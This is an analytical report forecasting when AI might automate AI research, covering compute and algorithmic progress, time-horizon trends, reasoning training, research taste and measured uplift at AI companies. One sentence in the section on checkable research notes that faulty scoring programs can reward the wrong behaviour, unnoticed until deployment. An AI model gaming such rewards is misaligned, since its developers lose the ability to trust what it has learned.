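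The highest estimate, 60-fold a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach a given capability. This measures how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability, for example by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation does little to help a company build the first model at a new level of capability, so the 60-fold figure is a poor guide to when AI will first automate research.

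If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold with threefold annual algorithmic progress and 50-fold with tenfold progress. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about two-fifths of the growth in the first case and three-fifths in the second. A forecaster who expects growth in training compute to slow therefore needs to know whether algorithmic progress would slow with it.

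### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that it would. They start with two equations. In the first, the 50% time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C times an algorithmic multiplier A:

Y = F(A × C)

The second equation describes how researchers improve their methods. It comes from the economics of innovation, with experiment compute E as the only input:

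growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

Here λ says how much extra experiment compute helps, and β says how quickly improvements become harder to find as methods get better. Suppose that E grows at a steady rate. If A grows too slowly, E^λ pulls ahead of A^β and the growth of A speeds up. If A grows too fast, the opposite happens. A therefore settles at the one pace that keeps the two in balance:

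growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

While compute grows as quickly as it has, half of this adjustment takes only months. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. If γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises for each 1% of extra effective compute, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + (λ/β) × growth rate of E)

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's R&D compute. Both then grow at the same rate, g, and the equation becomes

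growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

If γ is constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to 14 months. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has been constant because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. Their estimate of γ (about 0.45) and an earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI (about 0.95) imply that the time horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. In OpenAI's data, the two grew at nearly the same rate.

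They tested whether γ is constant on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but share the same training methods, so A is fixed within each family. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and also inferred time horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained most of the variation across 30 data points (an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

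The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with less text for its size than it could have used. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the amount a well-balanced model would have needed to predict text equally well, and R² rose to 0.949. On the fitted line, ten times as much training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

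Two families are a small sample, and some flattening remained after the adjustment. When the researchers allowed the trend to curve, the fit improved to 0.972 and their forecast became more pessimistic, because each gain in capability takes more compute than the last. In the curved version, a compute slowdown delays AI's ability to complete week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

The main forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. On this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. This delay is longer because more of the progress needed for 80% reliability would come after compute growth slows.

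### Time horizons since the forecast

AI has progressed faster than either version of the forecast implied. If the horizon doubled every seven months and reached one month in 2029, it would have been 2 to 6 hours in March 2026. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview that month, and even the bottom of its interval, 8.5 hours, is above the implied range.

These measurements cast doubt on the fixed proportion between compute and time horizons, though they do not test the predicted slowdown, which was not due until about 2028. For models released since 2024, METR's doubling time is about half the old one, so by Whitfill and colleagues' equation the growth rate of compute should have doubled. But OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI's Ho also wrote in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth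 in training compute.

The best-known candidate for the missing factor is reasoning training. Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. By Whitfill and colleagues' slope, a gain of that size would multiply the time horizon once, by 2.8. METR's figure of 16 hours is between three and eight times the forecast, and the data behind the forecast already included some of the gain from reasoning. Reasoning training therefore explains at most part of the gap. Either developers have kept finding gains of this kind, or a given amount of compute now produces more capability than it used to.

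### Whether better methods depend on more compute

Whitfill and colleagues leave research labour out of their main equations because they think experiment compute is the bottleneck. Adding human researchers to the equations changes the results little. If compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing at its usual 1.6-fold a year, the time horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

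AI systems that do research could change the result much more, because their numbers and ability could grow far faster than a company's staff. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their equations exclude this possibility by assumption, so their forecast is not evidence against an intelligence explosion. If AI labour can make up for scarce experiment compute, the dates they forecast are too late.

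*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that better methods and more compute are linked. The researchers trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Most made the models less than twice as efficient. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

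These gains are tiny compared with the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho's 2024 paper estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the discrepancy to scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about eightfold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one, which took more compute. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 raises an early Transformer's advantage to 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text multiplies the gain by another 3.7, and it too matters more at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can account for.

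Measured algorithmic progress can continue even after researchers stop inventing anything. Suppose that companies keep training the same kind of Transformer with ever more compute. Its advantage over the LSTM would keep growing, so a forecaster who used the LSTM as the baseline would find algorithmic progress of about 63% a year, while one who used an ordinary Transformer would find none. Part of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress is a by-product of growing compute, and would stop if compute stopped growing. Scale also affects the search for new methods, because an idea that helps only in large models will look mediocre in a small experiment.

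Gundlach and colleagues base this large conclusion on small experiments. Their biggest Transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Epoch AI's Ho points out that they extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also did no experiments on training data, which Ho thinks may explain much of the recent progress. Their results suggest that the dependence on scale may come mostly from the Transformer itself, because the later improvements they tested helped small and large models about equally. The Llama and Qwen families, both of which are Transformers, have similar slopes, which is consistent with this explanation.

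The case that algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth slowed is therefore stronger for the past decade as a whole than for the last two years. Developers might keep improving data and training problems with little extra compute, though they also use compute to generate synthetic data and to test what works.

### What will limit compute, and when

Chips are currently the tightest limit. An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory in a special package. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's supply of both the memory and the packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the supply of advanced processors. They could get more processors by outbidding phone and PC makers, but more memory required new factories. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* calls memory perhaps the most binding constraint as of late 2025.

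The supply of processors may be the next limit on the growth of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes advanced factory capacity as a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) already reported shortages at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all AI processors.

The leading companies have so far outgrown the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales recently have, they will reach that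 share in three years, by the end of 2028. They will run out of share to gain even sooner if Google, Meta and xAI expand as quickly. Once no share is left to gain, the leading companies' compute can grow no faster than the world's.

Electricity supply has not yet stopped the growth, but companies have to plan for it early. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a company that quadruples its compute in a year needs almost three times as much power. At that rate OpenAI would need about 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028, while all the world's AI data centres had tens of gigawatts in late 2025. OpenAI's own forecast is lower, at low double digits of gigawatts for 2027.

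A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so the largest sites of early 2028 are probably already under construction. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued, the largest site would have the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. The largest site in Epoch AI's list for that date, Meta's Hyperion, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million, which suggests a moderate slowdown.

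The length of training runs is another limit. Developers have lengthened their biggest runs by about 1.4-fold a year, but a run of more than about nine months is probably a waste, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless companies used more chips at once to compensate.

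Capital appears to be a less urgent constraint. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five biggest cloud companies were on course to be spending more on equipment and buildings than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026. But lenders have been willing to fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from the nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Financing could become a limit once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips. Quadrupling their compute each year would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

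Epoch AI was more optimistic in an earlier report, which was commissioned by Google DeepMind and is summarized in the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. It judged that the bottlenecks to scaling up training until 2030 could probably be overcome. Both views could be right for a time, because final training runs use a small part of a company's R&D compute. They can keep growing after growth in its total compute slows if the company takes chips away from experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, having fewer chips for experiments would slow the search for better methods.

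These limits will probably slow the growth of computing power between 2027 and 2030, but not stop it. If growth in the leading companies' compute slowed from fourfold or fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale would fall by 34% to 43%. The table shows a slightly worse case, in which this rate halves at the start of 2028 and the growth rate of time horizons halves with it. The calculation starts from an 80% horizon of 3.5 hours in March 2026, as in the previous section.

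| Length of task (80% reliability) | Doubling every 3.5 months, no slowdown | Doubling every 3.5 months, slowdown in 2028 | Doubling every 7 months, no slowdown | Doubling every 7 months, slowdown in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | November 2027 | November 2027 | June 2029 | November 2030 |
| Three months | April 2028 | July 2028 | May 2030 | September 2032 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | November 2028 | September 2029 | July 2031 | January 2035 |

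At the faster pace, AI can do month-long tasks before compute growth slows, and the slowdown delays year-long tasks by only ten months. At the slower pace, the same slowdown delays month-long tasks by 17 months and year-long tasks by three and a half years. The slowdown therefore delays slow forecasts more than fast ones, which widens the gap between them.

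## Judging whether reasoning models will go on to open-ended research

A trend justifies a forecast only if its cause persists. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than growth in compute would explain, and the best-known proposed explanation for the difference is reasoning training. Anyone who extends the recent trend to 2028 assumes that this training will keep improving models. That assumption could be wrong if developers cannot scale the training up much further, or if it helps mainly with work that a computer can check, which excludes much of research.

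### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training depends on differences between a model's attempts at the same problem. Suppose four of 16 attempts reach the right answer. Training then makes the steps in those four slightly more likely and the steps in the other 12 slightly less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing, so developers need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. Over many thousands of problems, the model picks up habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a step or dropping an approach that has stalled.

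Such habits make the model write more before it answers. Letting it write even more raises its scores further without more training. Developers therefore gained two new ways to use compute to improve models: reasoning training, which they pay for once, and longer thinking at run time, which they pay for on every use.

Easy checking helps agents both during training and at run time, according to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. During training, the checks supply the scores. At run time, an agent can write its own tests for a piece of software and revise until the software passes, so a bad decision along the way does little lasting harm. On work that is harder to check, agents make similar mistakes and often fail to notice them. Performance seems to drop most between tasks that an agent can check for itself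 and tasks that only its trainers can check. The further drop, to tasks that are hard for anyone to check, seems smaller.

The post estimates that in March 2026 public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That was around 20 times as long as their horizon on METR's tasks, while the author had expected it to be four times as long. In two large software projects, agents with an hour or two of written guidance did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. The horizon at 90% reliability was far shorter.

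### Whether reasoning training can keep scaling

Epoch AI argued in May 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training could not keep growing at its early pace. Developers had started with very little, and OpenAI used ten times as much for its o3 model as for o1, released months before. At that rate, reasoning training would use as much compute as the rest of training within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI estimated was growing about fourfold a year.

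Later in 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that reasoning training gives a model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as ordinary training does for the same compute. In ordinary training, a model receives a correction for every token it predicts, whereas in reasoning training it may write tens of thousands of tokens and learn only whether the answer was right. From OpenAI's published charts, Ord also estimated that raising a score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute at run time, or about 10,000 times as much in reasoning training.

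Growth by a factor of 10,000 takes 16 months at a tenfold increase every four months, but almost six years at the fivefold annual growth of training compute. If Ord's estimate is right, developers got a large gain quickly because they started from almost nothing, and they cannot repeat it.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying the shape of the curve. They found that the score R rises with reasoning-training compute C along an S-curve:

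R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the score at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only let the model approach it with less compute. The curve describes one model on one set of problems, so it does not imply a ceiling for the technology. It does imply that extra compute eventually adds little unless developers also find a better method, a better starting model or new problems.

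There is little sign that progress in checkable work has slowed, though Epoch AI's reasoning implies that progress should have begun to slow by about the middle of 2026. METR (2026) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged in September that it was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to speed up the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

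The argument about compute may still be correct. Redwood Research expected a large increase in training compute in 2026, mostly for the stage before reasoning training, and a better starting model raises the ceiling in the formula above. Companies do not publish enough information to separate the two causes. A forecaster can conclude that the predicted slowdown is late, but has no good reason to rule it out.

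### The argument from mathematics

If progress on checkable tasks does continue, the next problem is how much of AI research it will reach. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that it will reach nearly all of it. Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on a podcast and, until recently, expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. The essay puts AI as good as the best human AI researchers at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. The argument has four premises:

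1. AI now solves famous open problems, provided they are well specified.
2. It does so without being able to ask deep questions or open new fields.
3. AI research rewards persistent search and the combination of known ideas more than it rewards new theory.
4. AI research has measures of success that a computer can check, as mathematics does.

The evidence that AI can solve famous problems is now very strong. In 2024 models could solve almost no problems from a high-school competition. In May 2026 AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs among n points can lie exactly one unit apart. That autumn OpenAI's system solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in 88 hours. In the fortnight after Patel's essay, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.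 A computer checked the proof in the language Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory the same week, five hours apart.

These successes do not show how often AI fails, because companies announce the problems it solves. Failures hardly matter in mathematics, where a computer can pick out one correct proof from 50 attempts with little computation. They matter much more when only a large training run can show whether an idea improves a frontier model. If one idea in 50 does, testing the other 49 would be prohibitively expensive.

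In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), Ord accepts that AI is automating proof but argues that this would not automate mathematics. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out, unless it knew which statements to try. Human mathematicians somehow find the important questions without generating the rest. Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this. There is no good benchmark for the skill, so developers also lack a good reward for training it.

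Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without any such skill. That is true, but mathematicians had already identified the problem as important and stated it precisely. AI companies also have a ready-made goal, getting a better model from the same compute, but it is far less specific than a conjecture. Somebody still has to turn it into particular changes to test, and the number of possible changes grows explosively, much as the number of possible theorems does.

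A better reply for Patel is that the two fields have different aims. Mathematicians want understanding, so for them inventing topology matters more than settling any one conjecture, whereas AI companies want methods that work, even if nobody can explain them. Settling thousands of small conjectures would be very valuable to these companies. Ord's point about new fields is therefore a weak objection to Patel, but the point about choosing questions is still a fairly strong one.

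### Whether persistent search is enough

Patel's main example of search is the Transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen the promise of attention, its central mechanism. This suggests that progress depended on someone combining known ideas. But the argument relies on hindsight. In 2015 attention was one of many promising ideas, and nobody has counted the combinations that would have failed.

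The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time, gives a fuller record. Cunningham and Shetty, two METR researchers, report in their note *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) that 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Two of the largest savings, of 32% and 30%, came from techniques that already existed elsewhere. The Muon optimizer, an original idea, saved 21%. This supports Patel's view of what drives progress, although developers have since used Muon to train models with a trillion parameters.

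The record gives less support to the view that AI was already good at such work. By April 2026 AI had helped with only four of the improvements, and the two that Cunningham and Shetty describe saved about 1% each. Agents did better elsewhere. Google's AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of the code for training Gemini models by 23%. Andrej Karpathy let an agent experiment for two days on a small language model, and about 20 of its roughly 700 changes helped, cutting training time by 11%. He said the gains were real but the work was not yet groundbreaking research.

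Cunningham and Shetty compare such an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but can reach only the lower branches. The share of possible improvements still unpicked is

remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

where λ is the share within the agents' reach. A company spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, and r_H and r_A measure how quickly each kind of spending turns up improvements. Without human effort, the second term stays at 1 − λ. If agents can reach 40% of the improvements, no amount of spending on agents brings the remainder below 60%. Twice as many agents only get there sooner. Cunningham and Shetty judged, very loosely, that agents in March 2026 could add between a week's and a month's worth of professional work to a well-studied problem before they stalled.

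A new model can raise λ quickly, as happened in mathematics. The note quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had helped to solve about 50 of the easiest problems on a list left by Paul Erdős, and that some 600 remained. About six months later, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. AI research may be going the same way, since Claude Mythos 5.2 performed strongly in a version of the nanoGPT speedrun. METR based its judgement of the model mainly on that result, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

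### How much of AI research is cheap to check

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) quotes and answers Cindy Wu's objection to the premise that a computer can check success in AI research. Wu argues that most of the work is defining a measure that models cannot game, and that Patel skips this by assuming AI will automate the data as well.

Patel replies that researchers already have a good measure for the first stage of training, which is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. More general tests are possible too, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. As for data, Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the public training texts and model designs of 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and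 synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can filter and generate text without expertise in any other field.

This answers Wu for the first stage of training but not for reasoning training, where the data consists of problems and the programs that score them. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) reports that many researchers think much of the data they buy from specialist suppliers is very poor, though Lambert thinks the faults can be fixed. A faulty scoring program rewards the wrong behaviour, and this may go unnoticed until the model is in use.

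The Redwood post goes through AI R&D task by task, and finds that most of it is not cheap to check.

| Work | Is it cheap to check? |
|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification | Yes, by comparison with a slow version known to be correct |
| Building simple internal research tools | Yes |
| Improving prompts and the software around a model | Yes, where a good and cheap benchmark exists |
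| Building problems for reasoning training, and collecting data | Unclear, because flaws are hard to spot |
| Optimizing a full-scale training run | No, because each test is an expensive experiment |
| Thinking of experiments and interpreting their results | No, because both take judgement |

The speed of feedback also matters. Karpathy's agent trained each version of its small model for about five minutes, which allows about 288 trials a day, one after another. Chan and colleagues point out that a frontier training run can take three months or more, which allows at most four a year. Companies test ideas on small models first to get results sooner, but some ideas work only at large scale. Cunningham and Shetty give slow feedback as a reason to expect agents to take longer to automate the first stage of training than, say, prompting.

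Agents can also struggle on tasks that are easy to check. The Redwood author gave agents an AI R&D task whose results were easy to check but which people had already optimized heavily. The agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, compared with months' worth in the software projects. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and wasted time waiting for experiments to finish.

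Lambert does not expect general superintelligence but accepts much of Patel's premise. Training speed and the cost per answer are easy to measure, and Lambert thinks AI could automate research on the design and data of the current class of models within two or three years. Patel expects automated research to then lead to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, while Lambert expects cheaper and better models of much the same kind.

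### Measuring research taste

The more an experiment costs, the more it matters to choose well, so the case for full automation depends heavily on research taste. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) measured some of this taste by giving models pairs of research ideas and asking which had worked better in experiments. A version of GPT-4.1 they had trained for this task, with access to earlier papers, chose correctly 77% of the time. On ideas about language processing, it scored 64%, compared with 49% for human experts. Leading models without this training did no better than chance.

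The result weakens Ord's point about the missing reward, at least for AI research. Every finished experiment shows whether an idea worked, and AI companies have records of many experiments. But choosing between two ideas already written down is much easier than producing one worth testing.

Anthropic studied a later step, in which a researcher decides what to do next. Its staff found 129 moments in real work sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed models each session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

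Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, so the 64% figure does not show that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, but with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, and the model being tested and the judge were both versions of Claude. The study is good evidence that this kind of judgement is improving, but it is not a reliable basis for estimating how fast.

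*“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures taste by how much compute a model needs to get equally good results. The model has to design experiments to reach a goal, such as adapting another model to a particular task, and better taste means using less compute. Progress on the benchmark sped up around the start of 2026. The Redwood author is more pessimistic after months of using agents for safety research, and reports that poor judgement was the biggest obstacle and that agents' judgement was improving much more slowly than their general abilities. Agents seemed at least several years away from using costly experiments as efficiently as the best human experts.

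Even so, the same author thinks, as Anthropic does, that agents could greatly speed up research without excellent taste. With moderate improvements, they might resemble very fast engineers with mediocre taste, and people would still supply the ideas.

### Automating a whole research project

Several groups have tried to automate research from start to finish. The most impressive result comes from Anthropic, whose agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, reaching 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem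 and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Results are worse when people judge the work as research. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that produced its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, where the bar is usually lower than at the conference itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, and report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. The three researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

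The difference between these outcomes fits the Redwood account. Anthropic's agents had a number to raise and could check their progress at any time, whereas the agents whose papers failed had to decide for themselves what would count as a contribution.

### Whether the gap is widening

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Todd thinks critics confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check.

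Both can be right, because the gap in hours can grow while the delay in years stays the same. Suppose that AI's time horizon on checkable work grows tenfold a year, and that its horizon on open-ended work follows the same path two years later. When the horizon on checkable work is 100 hours, the horizon on open-ended work is one hour. A year later they are 1,000 hours and ten hours. The gap has grown from 99 hours to 990, but the delay is still two years. A forecaster needs to know whether the delay is growing.

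Todd's examples suggest that progress on harder-to-check work is fast. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. On another benchmark, models grade over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and they would match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May, as judged by another copy of Claude. But the example it gives is finding the cause of a crash, which had no set method but was easy to check because anyone could see whether the crash had stopped.

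Other evidence suggests that the delay is growing. Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon rose more slowly than benchmarks implied. Todd concedes that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be among the slower skills. The Redwood author's tentative explanation is that, outside the subjects companies focus on in reasoning training, taste comes mostly from the first stage of training, where progress is perhaps two to three times slower than in AI overall. If so, a skill two years behind would need four to six years to reach the level checkable skills have today.

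## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research today

AI can save researchers time even if its research taste is mediocre, and AI companies already hand much of their work to agents, so the time saved should show up in the companies' own data. Full automation by 2028 is more plausible if research has already sped up a great deal than if agents have only changed how people write code.

### Use, uplift and acceleration

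The published figures mix three quantities: use, uplift and acceleration. Use is the amount of work that people give to agents, measured in running time, money or lines of code. Uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Acceleration is the current pace of capability progress divided by its pace in an earlier period.

A team can use AI heavily and still get only a small uplift and an even smaller acceleration in progress. Suppose a team's agents run for three hours for every hour a person works. Much of their output is wrong or unimportant, so the team achieves only what it could have done without them by working 1.5 times as fast, which is an uplift of 1.5. The team still has to wait for experiments, so its search for better methods might go only 1.2 times as fast. Part of the company's progress comes from bigger training runs,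 which the agents do not affect, so overall progress might speed up by 10% to 15%.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures how long its agents run. Fortune presented it as a striking detail of how AI is accelerating the company's research, but it measures use rather than uplift, which is how much more productive AI makes the staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a good test of uplift. A company has a fourfold uplift if it would be equally happy to give up AI and have its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings.

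### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. At that time, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000. In November, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day.

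OpenAI also estimates how often the agents succeed. For its September figures, it had an AI classifier review work sessions, kept those with a clear outcome, and sorted them by how long the work would have taken a person. In November the company reported that agents had completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

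A rough calculation shows how much these success rates could speed up a researcher. Suppose a researcher has ten three-hour tasks, spends half an hour per task explaining it to an AI and checking the result, and redoes every failure by hand. With a 23% success rate, the tasks take 28 hours instead of 30. With 46%, they take 21 hours, so the researcher works 1.4 times as fast. The speedup would be 2.7 times with a 79% success rate and 1.1 times with 25%.

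When an agent runs into trouble, researchers often step in instead of starting again. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data involved at least one human intervention. Success rates also depend on which tasks people assign. OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents longer and higher-level tasks, which could hold the rates down even as the agents improve.

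OpenAI's other measures are harder to interpret. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that agents have removed a delay, but it doesn't show how long the delay was.

Anthropic's best-known figures are about code. Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits, before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, to more than 80% in May 2026. Contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, notes Anthropic's caveat that the true productivity gain is almost certainly smaller.

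In September Anthropic added that Claude was leading 26% of its R&D work by August, up from about 1% early in the year. If people would otherwise have done all of that work, and it now took none of their time, they could finish the whole workload 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), before counting any help with the other 74%. The increase since early in the year is more striking than the 26% itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

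### What eight times the code is worth

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what uplift an eightfold increase in code implies. The simplest model multiplies code by all other research work, with each raised to the power of its share of researchers' time before AI:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding (β = 0.5) and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

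The estimated uplift depends little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, because researchers would move their time to wherever it was most useful. Suppose extra code is worth little without more thinking and more experiments. Researchers would then cut their coding to about 17% of their time, so AI would have to make them 23 times as fast at coding for them to produce eight times the code. They would put the time they saved into other work, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code were an excellent substitute for other work, they would spend 95% of their time coding. A 4.2-fold gain in coding speed would then be enough to explain the extra code, and the uplift would be 3.1.

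The share of time that researchers used to spend coding affects the estimated uplift much more. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share was 30%, and 4.3 if it was 70%.

Eight times as much code may also be less than eight times as useful. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code the most, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when allowed to use AI (95% interval 1.2 to 2.6). If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is about two. Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's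 tasks, which nobody would have written by hand.

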